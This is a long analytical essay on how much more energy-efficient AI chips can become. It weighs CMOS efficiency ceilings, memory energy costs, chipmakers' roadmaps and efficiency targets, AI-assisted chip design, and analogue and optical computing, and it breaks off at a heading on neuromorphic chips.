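A chip could do between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule if only its transistors used energy, and between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ if only its wires did. The paper gives a narrower range for wires, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which doesn't match its own inputs. With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, and the chip does about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

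Ho and colleagues then drew random values from all the ranges many times and averaged the results. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This is about half the figure from the middle values, because a high value for either term dominates the total. To convert the ceiling to 16 bits, they assumed that an operation on numbers four times as long takes 16 times the energy. The 16-bit ceiling is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

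In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues say efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. That range covers roughly one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so it leaves out about a third of the probability if the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A range of two standard deviations either side would run from about 8 to 5,000.

### How long the remaining gains could last

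The H100 dates from 2022. The time to reach the efficiency ceiling is the logarithm of the remaining gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 16 years.

| Remaining gain from the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 12 years (2034) | 17 years (2039) |
| 200 times | 16 years (2038) | 23 years (2045) |
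| 1,000 times | 21 years (2043) | 30 years (2052) |

These dates assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling. Progress would more likely slow as the easier savings ran out, so chips would reach the ceiling later. The remaining gain is still small by historical standards. Ho and colleagues estimate that operations per joule have risen roughly a quadrillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer from 1946.

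A limit on operations per joule also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 16-bit ceiling allows at most about 10²² operations per dollar, even if the chips are free. An H100 running at its peak for five years does about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Most of that cost is the chip itself. Ho and colleagues put its price at $30,000 in 2023 and five years of electricity at about $3,000.

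Newer chips do not seem any closer to the efficiency ceiling when they use shorter numbers. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 13.4 petaFLOP/s and 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about 245 times below the 4-bit ceiling, while the older H100 is 207 times below the 16-bit ceiling. This is probably because of how the model treats number formats.

### Does energy fall with the square of the bit width?

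In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so a 4-bit multiplier combines 16 pairs of bits and a 16-bit multiplier combines 256. This is why Ho and colleagues expect the energy to fall fourfold each time the number of bits halves. But the energy used by other parts of the work falls more slowly. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its number of bits, and a floating-point number includes an exponent, which the circuit adds instead of multiplying.

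Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, finds that efficiency rises two- to fourfold with each halving. Nvidia's B200 is at the bottom of that range, because it does exactly twice as many operations per second each time. As a result, the same chip appears to have very different amounts of room left:

| Format | B200, operations per joule | Ceiling | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 times |
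| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 260 times |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 520 times |

If the ceiling only doubled with each halving of the number of bits, the 4-bit figure would imply a 16-bit ceiling of 1.2 × 10¹⁵, about 830 times the H100's efficiency. The choice of scaling rule can therefore change the headline result by a factor of four. The 4-bit ceiling is safer to use because Ho and colleagues calculated it directly.

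### Voltage, wires and leakage

Wire energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the efficiency limit depends heavily on the assumed minimum voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on and off states then barely differ. Other studies that Ho and colleagues cite put the most efficient voltage for a multiplier at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages transistors switch more slowly and leak for longer during each operation. One group argues that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

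The history of chip voltages suggests that the higher figure is more likely. Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, calculated that the most efficient voltage for the transistors of the time was already below 0.5 volts. More than 25 years later, chips still have not reached that level, partly because their makers also want speed. With the voltage fixed at 0.5 volts and everything else at the middle of its range, energy per operation is about 2.6 times higher, which reduces the gain from 200-fold to about 80-fold.

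The assumptions about wires are also optimistic. The model's pessimistic values are close to the projections for the late 2030s in the chip industry's 2022 roadmap: no reduction in capacitance per length, 0.6 volts, and transistors 38 nanometres apart instead of 48. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the ceiling is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 4 bits, only 13 times Jalapeño's rating. The central estimate therefore relies on improvements beyond those in the roadmap.

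Smaller transistors would shorten the wires, but Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. The lowest energies per switch would also be hard to reach, since 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 0.1 volts corresponds to moving about two electrons.

Leakage may be a bigger problem than Ho and colleagues assume. They left it out of their model because it can be tiny in FinFETs, the three-dimensional transistors that became common in the 2010s. If an H100's 80 billion transistors each leaked as little as one published FinFET, they would lose about 0.01 watts in total, compared with 520 watts for an older, flat design.

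Chips in service seem to do much worse. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) simulated in detail four generations of chips modelled on Google's TPUs. Static power, which a chip draws whether or not its circuits are switching, made up 30% to 72% of the energy the chips used while busy. Chips built for speed probably use leakier transistors than the ones Ho and colleagues had in mind. If static power kept the same share at the ceiling, the 200-fold gain would fall to between 60-fold and 145-fold. Designers could avoid some of this loss by cutting power to idle parts of the chip, which saved an average of 15.5% of the energy in the simulations.

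### Memory outside the processor

Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit alone, so their model leaves out the long paths to external memory (HBM), which is the most important omission for language models.

*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos et al., 2026) reports the measured power use of the high bandwidth memory (HBM) in three Nvidia H200 GPUs. During heavy reading, one GPU's memory drew up to 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt budget. This is 6.9 picojoules per bit at the measured speed. Using a power model checked against these GPUs, the paper projects 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit for the next generation, HBM4. At its top speed, HBM4 would use about the same energy per bit as the H200's memory, or up to 6% less at lower voltages.

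A chip at the 16-bit ceiling would use 3.4 femtojoules per operation. Reading one 16-bit parameter at 6.5 picojoules per bit would take 104,000 femtojoules, and the chip needs only two operations per token for each parameter. One read would therefore have to serve about 15,000 tokens before arithmetic used as much energy as memory, compared with about 180 tokens on an H100. If a service today spends equal amounts of energy on arithmetic and memory, even perfectly efficient arithmetic would at most double its tokens per joule.

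Memory can use less energy, mainly through shorter wires. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in reasoning models, estimates that moving a bit within a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre. The wire formula gives the same figure at today's capacitance and one volt. *RPU* starts from a lower published value for current HBM, 3.44 picojoules per bit, and proposes smaller stacks that would need only 1.45 but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. Even with these stacks, a read would have to serve about 3,400 tokens before arithmetic at the efficiency ceiling used as much energy as the read itself.

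### Other estimates

Later estimates of the remaining efficiency gains often use the same work. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a gain of about 100-fold within present technology, but this is the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues rounded to the nearest power of ten. The paper's own calculation is for technologies that approach the Landauer limit. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, a chip at that limit could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought puts the current level at 10¹³, so the possible gain is about three million-fold.

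Estimates of how far chips are from the Landauer limit also vary with what they count. DeBenedictis and colleagues put computers in 2016 at 100 to 10,000 times the limit per logic operation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 1,000 to a million times the limit per switch of a logic gate, but 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times per token, because one token takes about 10¹² operations and each of those involves many erasures. The per-token figure is a poor measure of circuit efficiency, since a better algorithm could reduce it on the same chip.

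A 2005 prediction shows why such numbers need error ranges. The paper, which Ho and colleagues discuss, put the maximum for the technology of its day at about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. El Capitan, a supercomputer from 2024, performs 59 billion per joule by Sharma's figures. It is impossible to tell whether the prediction was wrong, because the technology had changed and the prediction had no error range.

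### The brain as an example of efficient computing

The human brain uses about 20 watts, less than 3% of the 700 watts an H100 uses. Physics therefore allows a great deal of thinking on little power, although the brain doesn't use CMOS. Its efficiency is hard to compare with a chip's because researchers disagree widely about how many operations it performs.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts one operation each time a signal crosses a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. With 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses, each active 0.7 times a second on average, the brain does 70 to 700 trillion operations per second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He consulted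 more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. Sharma reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and notes that the total rises if one also counts processing within each cell and slower chemical signals.

| Source | Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Sharma | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
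| *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Jalapeño already does more operations per joule than the brain by the lowest of these estimates, but by the highest, the brain does about ten times as many as the best possible CMOS chip could. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that FLOP/s may be the wrong measure for a nervous system.

Comparing energy per word avoids the problem of counting operations. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain of a person speaking about 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules per word, including the energy for everything else it does at the same time. He found that 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs used less energy per word, but this result depends on batching. In the single-user example above, Gemma 4 31B needs about 8 joules per word (6 per token) for memory reads alone.

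The brain does not use batching, and it stores memory in its synapses, where it also does much of its processing. Like chips, it still spends most of its energy moving information. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

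## Manufacturers' plans for more efficient chips

Chipmakers have already settled much of how AI chips will be made around 2030. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) cites C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, as saying that it needs five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high volume. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a company slide showing energy efficiency rising 4.2-fold from a 2018 process to one due in 2028. That is 15% a year, while the efficiency of AI chips has grown by 26% to 40% a year. The rest of the growth has to come from number formats, circuit design, memory and packaging.

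### Transistors and power wiring

In a transistor, a voltage on the gate switches the current through a channel on or off. The gate of a FinFET covers three sides of the channel. In the gate-all-around transistors that TSMC introduced with its N2 process in 2025, the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each of them. This gives the gate better control of the current than in a FinFET, so less current leaks through when the transistor is off, and the transistor still works well at a lower voltage.

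Because energy rises with the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.6 saves about 27% of the energy. Lammers, a technology writer, reports that TSMC considers its N2 transistors especially good below 0.6 volts, where they gain 20% in speed. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update* (2020), part of a long-running industry forecast (IRDS), predicted that gate-all-around transistors would allow some reduction in voltage, but not continued reductions. For later years it listed only new kinds of switch, most of them slower than CMOS at normal voltages.

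In most chips, power wires and signal wires share limited space in the layers above the transistors. The next change, backside power delivery, moves the power wires to the other side of the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* explains that this steadies the voltage at the transistors and leaves room for simpler signal routes with less resistance and capacitance. It also complicates manufacturing and causes heat problems that have not been solved, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Details Cutting-Edge 1.4nm Chip Node With Big Speed And Efficiency Gains*.

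The table draws on TSMC (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is an improved version of N2.

| Process | Volume production | Main change | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | Backside power | 15% to 20% less than N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | Refinement of N2P | 8% to 10% less than N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | Second-generation gate-all-around | 25% to 30% less than N2 |
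| A13 | 2029 | A14 with 6% less area | Not disclosed |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 generation with backside power | Not disclosed |

Customers can take the gain as lower power or higher speed, but not both in full. A14, for example, offers either 25% to 30% less power or 10% to 15% more speed.

TSMC now plans a new process for phones every year and one for AI data centres, A16 and then A12, every two years. Nvidia's 2026 GPU, Rubin, uses a process from TSMC's older 3-nanometre family. If N2 gives the 30% power saving that TSMC says is typical of a new generation, moving from Rubin's process to A16 would allow 1.7 to 1.8 times as many operations per joule. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, moving from Rubin's process to A12 would allow 2.2 to 2.6 times as many operations per joule, but few chips are likely to use A12 before 2030.

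### Shorter numbers, closer memory and optical links

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and move, but how much a chip gains from them depends on how its designers divide the silicon between number formats. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles peak speed on a B200 and nearly triples it on a B300. Tom's Hardware lists OpenAI's Jalapeño at 3.4 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 13.4 at 4 bits, which is 3.9 times as fast. The increase is so large partly because Jalapeño is slow at 8 bits, where the B200 reaches 4.5 petaFLOP/s. Makers have little room to shorten numbers further, since a 2-bit number can take only four values.

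TSMC plans to improve memory mainly by fitting more of it around the processors. It measures its packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The company now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. At the speed of a typical 2026 stack, 20 stacks would deliver 41 TB per second, nearly twice the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. But the energy per bit would hardly change. According to the projection in the last section, HBM4 uses at most 6% less energy per bit than the H200's memory.

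Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would save more energy, because data would travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the package and the processor's edge. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) estimated in a presentation that hybrid bonding, a way to stack chips with very closely spaced connections, can make those connections three times as energy-efficient and 15 times as dense. The gain for a whole memory read would be smaller, because the memory itself uses 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules that an A100 needs to read one bit, and shorter connections don't reduce that part. If everything else became three times as efficient, reading a bit would take 7.4 picojoules, which is nearly 1.8 times as efficient as now.

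Heat is the main obstacle to stacking, because the layers trap it. The 2020 IRDS predicted that heat could limit processors to an average of 0.8 GHz by 2034, although their circuits could otherwise run at 2.9 GHz. TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as between two N2 chips.

Optical links save energy over longer distances. Data centres already use light between racks, but the module that converts electrical signals to light usually plugs into the circuit board, some distance from the chip, and driving a fast electrical signal across the board takes a lot of power. TSMC plans to put the converter inside the chip's package, with production starting in 2026. It says that this halves the power and cuts the delay tenfold compared with a pluggable version on the board. These gains apply only to the link, not to traffic within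 a chip, and light still takes the same time to cross the data centre.

### From Blackwell to Vera Rubin

Nvidia's last two upgrades drew on these sources of improvement in very different proportions. The table compares the H200, the GB300 (the later version of Blackwell) and Vera Rubin.

| Source of gain | H200 to GB300 | GB300 to Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Same 5-nanometre family | One generation, about 1.4 times the operations per joule |
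| Number format | 8 bits to 4, nearly 3 times the peak speed | No shorter format |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 1.7 times | 2.75 times |
| Memory capacity per GPU | About 2 times | About the same |
| GPUs in a linked group | 8 to 72 | 72 in both |

The process figure is an estimate based on TSMC's typical power saving of 30%. The earlier upgrade did not use a new process, which helps explain why the GB300 is only 1.25 times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits.

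In the training test described earlier, a Rubin GPU was 1.9 times as fast as a GB300. If the manufacturing process accounted for a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of about 1.35 came from some mixture of higher power and better circuit design, memory and links. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

Decoding for a single user gains more from the faster memory, which shortens the user's wait. But each read takes about as much energy as before, so the memory energy per token stays about the same. At the energy per bit measured on the H200, a GB300 reading at its full 8 TB per second would use about 440 watts on memory. A Rubin GPU reading at 22 TB per second would use about 1,100 watts, even at the lower energy that researchers project for HBM4.

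Multiplied together, the process and bandwidth gains give only about a fourfold improvement, and even that overstates the energy saving. Most of the 30-fold gain per megawatt that Nvidia advertises for one coding workload must therefore come from software, links and the speed chosen for the comparison.

### Targets for the next ten to twenty years

Several organisations have set goals well above what manufacturing alone can provide. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024. It estimates a fourfold gain by mid-2026, compared with the threefold gain it had planned (Mitchell, 2026, *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026*).

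The US Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades programme aims to make microelectronics in general 100 times more energy-efficient in ten years and 1,000 times in twenty, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026). The programme's draft roadmap followed a year of work with outside organisations, according to *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024).

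*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets the most ambitious goal, which is to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient in ten years. Its 30 or so contributors include researchers at Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM and OpenAI.

| Target | Approximate period | Gain | Rate needed per year | Gain at the historical 26% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD racks | 2024 to 2030 | 20 times | 65% | 4 to 8 times |
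| Department of Energy, first target | 2024 to 2034 | 100 times | 58% | 10 to 29 times |
| Department of Energy, second target | 2024 to 2044 | 1,000 times | 41% | 100 to 840 times |
| *AI+HW 2035* | 2025 to 2035 | 1,000 times | 100% | 10 to 29 times |

AMD says it is ahead of schedule. It estimates a fourfold gain in efficiency over two to two and a half years, or 74% to 100% a year, and another fivefold gain by 2030 would require about 50% a year. But the estimate combines measurements with modelled figures for products that did not yet have final performance data. During this period AMD, like Nvidia, could also gain from larger racks and number formats with fewer bits. The company says its progress is more than double the historical trend, which implies that the trend would have given less than a twofold gain.

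In AMD's projection for 2030, about two racks would do the training work of 570 racks from 2024, with a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would be more efficient but would still draw about 14 times as much power, because it would do 285 times as much work.

The Department of Energy's two targets, a 100-fold gain in ten years and a 1,000-fold gain in twenty, imply faster progress in the first decade than in the second. The programme's partners have pledged to double efficiency every two years, according to the *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025) from SLAC, a national laboratory that helps to run the programme. Doubling at that rate gives about 1,000-fold in twenty years but only 32-fold in ten. Efficiency would have to improve much faster than pledged to reach 100-fold in the first decade, after which 26% a year would be enough to meet the second target. The twenty-year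 target is close to the upper end of the historical trend, but that trend would have to last for two more decades. The target also exceeds the last section's central estimate for CMOS, a roughly 200-fold improvement over the H100.

Mamaluy and colleagues explain why better transistors alone won't be enough. One switch of a modern gate-all-around transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is a thousandth of a femtojoule). A digital circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total takes 100 to 5,000 femtojoules, because it needs thousands of switches and the wires between them. They put a whole GPU system at 10,000 to 100,000 femtojoules per operation. They translate the government's targets into 1 to 100 femtojoules and argue that reaching them will probably require analog or other unconventional circuits.

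The size of a claimed improvement depends on the starting point. Jalapeño's peak rating works out to about 52 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, which is already inside the target range. But Mamaluy and colleagues count electricity at the wall plug, including memory traffic, cooling and idle equipment, while a peak rating assumes that the arithmetic units are always busy. A company could therefore announce a 100-fold improvement by comparing an old system's real consumption with a new chip's peak rating.

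Chen and colleagues expect the 1,000-fold gain to come from models and software as well as hardware. They define efficiency as useful capability per joule, and their plan includes simpler models, training with numbers stored in fewer bits, and memory stacked closely with processors. If hardware kept improving at 40% a year, it would contribute a factor of 29 over the decade, and models and software would have to supply the remaining factor of 35. The goal is therefore less extreme than it looks beside the other rows of the table, but it is harder to test because the result depends on how one measures capability.

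### How earlier roadmaps turned out

The IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems* page lists a 2025 Update as the newest edition of the IRDS. Older editions are more useful for judging the roadmap's accuracy because some of their forecast dates have arrived. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update* (2023) forecast the specifications of high-end GPUs up to 2034. The last column of the table shows what Nvidia had built by 2026.

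| Specification | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2034 | Nvidia chips by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 8 (GB300), 22 (Rubin) |
| Memory, GB | 512 | 1,024 | 288 (GB300 and Rubin) |
| Highest power, watts | 700 | 700 | 1,400 (GB300) |
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 2,640 | 3,200 | about 4,500 (B200) |

The speeds in the last row are twice the usual ratings because they assume that half of a model's parameters are zeros, which the chip skips. The forecast starts from 2,000 trillion operations per second for 2022, which matches Nvidia's rating for an H100 under that assumption, so the B200 figure uses it too.

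The roadmap's forecasts were far too low for speed and bandwidth, and too high for memory capacity. One reason for the low forecasts is that the roadmap kept power at 700 watts, whereas chipmakers let it rise. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists 1,400 watts for Nvidia's B300 and 1,600 for AMD's MI400X. The roadmap also underestimated efficiency. Its figures for 2034 imply about 4.6 trillion operations per joule, but the 1,000-watt B200 already reached 4.5 trillion. The IEEE called this edition a minor update and left a fuller revision to the following year.

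Forecasts about transistors have a mixed record. The 2020 edition of the IRDS forecast that FinFETs would last until about 2025, and TSMC did move to gate-all-around transistors that year. It also forecast that the main dimensions of transistors would stop shrinking around 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, the research centre imec now expects one of these, the spacing between gates, to stop shrinking in 2030. The minimum spacing was harder to predict. An early IRDS white paper, described in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, put it at 24 nanometres, and the 2020 edition raised it to 38.

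New structures have tended to arrive late. The 2020 edition gave 2028 as the year manufacturers would start stacking the two types of CMOS transistor, but Wccftech now gives 2034 for the first such process. *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reports a stacked design with 70% better efficiency at equal performance, but such announcements come years before mass production. Backside power has also been delayed. Intel planned to introduce it in 2024 with its 20A process, but cancelled 20A and moved the technique to the next process. TSMC now lists A16 for 2027 instead of 2026, although it says the process will be ready in 2026 and that the timing depends on customers.

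The energy forecasts are harder to evaluate. In 2020 the IRDS set a goal of at least 30% less energy per switch with each generation but predicted an average reduction of only 11%, which would roughly halve the energy over six generations, by 2034. TSMC's slide shows about 30% less power per generation, but that figure is for a chip design running at a fixed speed, not a single switch, and TSMC has an interest in showing its processes at their best. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, are closer to the IRDS's prediction, writing that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

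This record suggests that the dates given for new transistors are the earliest likely ones. It gives less reason to doubt forecasts of fast progress in whole chips, because chipmakers have found gains from packaging, number formats and higher power that were not in the 2023 roadmap.

### Chips designed with AI

AI tools could speed up these plans by shortening design work or finding better circuits. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best-known test of both. Tom's Hardware reports that engineers began writing the detailed description of its logic in February 2025 and sent the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, that November. The first chips arrived in May 2026 and were running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that month.

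Nine months is an exceptionally short time to design a chip, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. OpenAI worked with Broadcom, an experienced chip designer, and reused some existing designs for the chip's external connections. Its engineers also wrote more than half of the core in XLS, a language that lets them describe circuits at a higher level. This was OpenAI's first chip, so the company has no earlier project of its own to compare it with. Design also accounts for less than half of the time from the start of work to deployment. Even if OpenAI deploys the chip by the end of 2026, as planned, nearly two years will have passed since the work began.

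OpenAI reports that AI improved on human designs for some of the circuits, with gains of 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a 32-bit adder that accumulates results. The matrix units also became 10% smaller. The models searched for improvements in power, speed and area together, and the first three percentages don't separate these, so those gains are not necessarily energy savings. They also don't apply to the whole chip, and a better multiplier doesn't reduce the energy used to read memory.

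TSMC estimates smaller savings for complete designs. According to Tom's Hardware, AI tools that arrange a chip's circuits and wires can save about 5% of its power, and a better choice of metal layers can save another 2%. The combined 7% equals about half a year of progress in TSMC's manufacturing, though not every design would gain all of it. So far, AI has made particular circuits more efficient, but there is no public evidence of a large saving across a whole chip. A shorter design phase can still help indirectly, because a company that finishes sooner can use newer memory and a newer manufacturing process, and can fit the chip to the models it is running at the time.

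## Laboratory and early commercial circuits that depart from today's designs

The chips that manufacturers plan to release still work in the same basic way as an H100, fetching parameters from memory, multiplying them digitally, and losing the energy used to switch each transistor as heat. Researchers and a few companies are building circuits that change one of these steps. Analogue and optical circuits replace digital multiplication, neuromorphic chips do no work until a signal arrives, reversible circuits recover some of the energy, and hardwired chips never fetch parameters. A hardwired chip from the startup Taalas already generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The other approaches have so far been demonstrated only on much smaller models or in simple test circuits.

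### Why a better component helps less than expected

If arithmetic uses 20% of a system's energy, and memory, networking and everything else use 80%, a circuit that makes arithmetic 100 times as efficient makes the whole system only about 1.25 times as efficient. For every 100 joules the old system used, the new one uses 0.2 joules for arithmetic and still 80 for the rest, and 100 ÷ 80.2 ≈ 1.25. The gain would still be about 1.25 times if arithmetic used no energy at all.

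In general, if a component uses a share f of the energy and becomes k times as efficient, the whole system improves by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

| Share of energy the new circuit affects | Gain in that share | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | 1.22 times |
| 20% | 100 times | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

A modest improvement to most of the system therefore helps more than a huge improvement to a small part. Because moving data takes so much time and energy, designs that avoid moving parameters can gain more than designs that only improve multiplication.

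### Analogue computing in memory

In an analogue in-memory chip, the cells that store the parameters also multiply the inputs by them. Each cell holds a parameter as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows of a grid of cells. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the wire they share. If two cells in a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the column carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamps, the sum of the two products. A grid of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving any parameters.

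One of the most advanced examples is HERMES, an IBM research chip from 2023 with 64 such grids. Its cells use phase-change memory, in which pulses of heat switch a material between a crystalline state that conducts electricity well and a disordered one that conducts it poorly. IBM reported 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten categories. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that the chip does up to 9.76 trillion operations per joule, or about 102 femtojoules each, and 2.48 trillion per joule in a slower mode that reads the cells more precisely.

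Katti and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, but that rating assumes that half of the parameters are zeros, which the GPU can skip. Without this assumption, the H100 does 2.8 trillion. HERMES is then 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in its precise mode. The HERMES figures cover only matrix multiplication, while the H100's 700 watts include its external memory. But an H100 serving one user runs far below its peak because it waits for parameters, which HERMES doesn't have to do.

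The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert its inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into bits. A large grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication, since one conversion at the foot of a column covers 256 multiplications. But for each extra bit of precision, the converter has to distinguish twice as many levels of current. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2022) describes a design that does without conventional converters and is 11.6 times as energy-efficient as a result. If the change in converters explains the whole gain, conversion had been using about 91% of the energy.

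Surveys differ on how serious this problem still is. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that conversion, calibration and imperfect devices can cancel the savings for the whole system. Katti and colleagues consider conversion a lesser problem for chips like HERMES than variation between memory cells and the small number of parameters that fit on a chip.

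A HERMES chip holds too few parameters for a large model. Its 64 grids of 65,536 cells hold 4.2 million parameters, so Gemma 4 31B would need about 7,300 chips. Together they would cover 1.05 square metres, the area of about 15 wafers, while a single B200 can store the model several times over. Newer manufacturing would shrink the cells, but closing this gap would require an enormous reduction in their size.

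Attention is also a poor fit for crossbars. A crossbar works well when the numbers stored in it stay the same, as parameters do, but the KV cache grows with every token. The chip would have to either keep rewriting its cells, which is slow in phase-change memory, or compute attention in digital circuits. Xu and colleagues expect practical designs to combine crossbars with digital circuits. The energy used by the digital part then limits the overall gain.

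Mamaluy and colleagues see more potential in a different analogue scheme, which uses two transistors and one capacitor per parameter. It multiplies by moving charge a few times, which could meet their target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, although that estimate covers the device alone. The scheme also needs a new kind of transistor. Chipmakers design today's transistors to switch cleanly between on and off, but analogue circuits need a smooth response and very little leakage.

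### Optical computing

An optical processor represents numbers by the strength or phase of light. To multiply, tiny components on the chip dim the light, or make beams interfere, by an amount that depends on a parameter. A detector then receives several beams and outputs their sum as an electric current. Light travels without charging a wire, and many colours can share one path without disturbing each other.

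The best demonstration so far comes from Lightmatter, an American company that described a photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025. Earlier optical chips had mostly handled toy problems. Lightmatter's ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the 2018 language model BERT (which analyses text instead of writing it) and a program that plays Atari games. On many of these tasks, its accuracy was close to that of ordinary electronics.

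The optical processor did 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, using a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share an exponent. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at 16 bits. The experiment is good evidence that optical arithmetic can be accurate enough for real networks, but it is not yet evidence of an energy saving.

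Much of the energy goes into the lasers, the circuits that control the optical components, the detectors, and the same kind of converters that an analogue memory chip needs. Optical components also can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, so they take up far more room than transistors. A model with billions of parameters won't fit, so the processor has to keep loading parameters from electronic memory. Optical arithmetic then resembles the 20% case in the table above, because it improves the multiplication but not the memory reads. The optical links in TSMC's plans are a safer use of light, because they only carry data.

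### Neuromorphic chips

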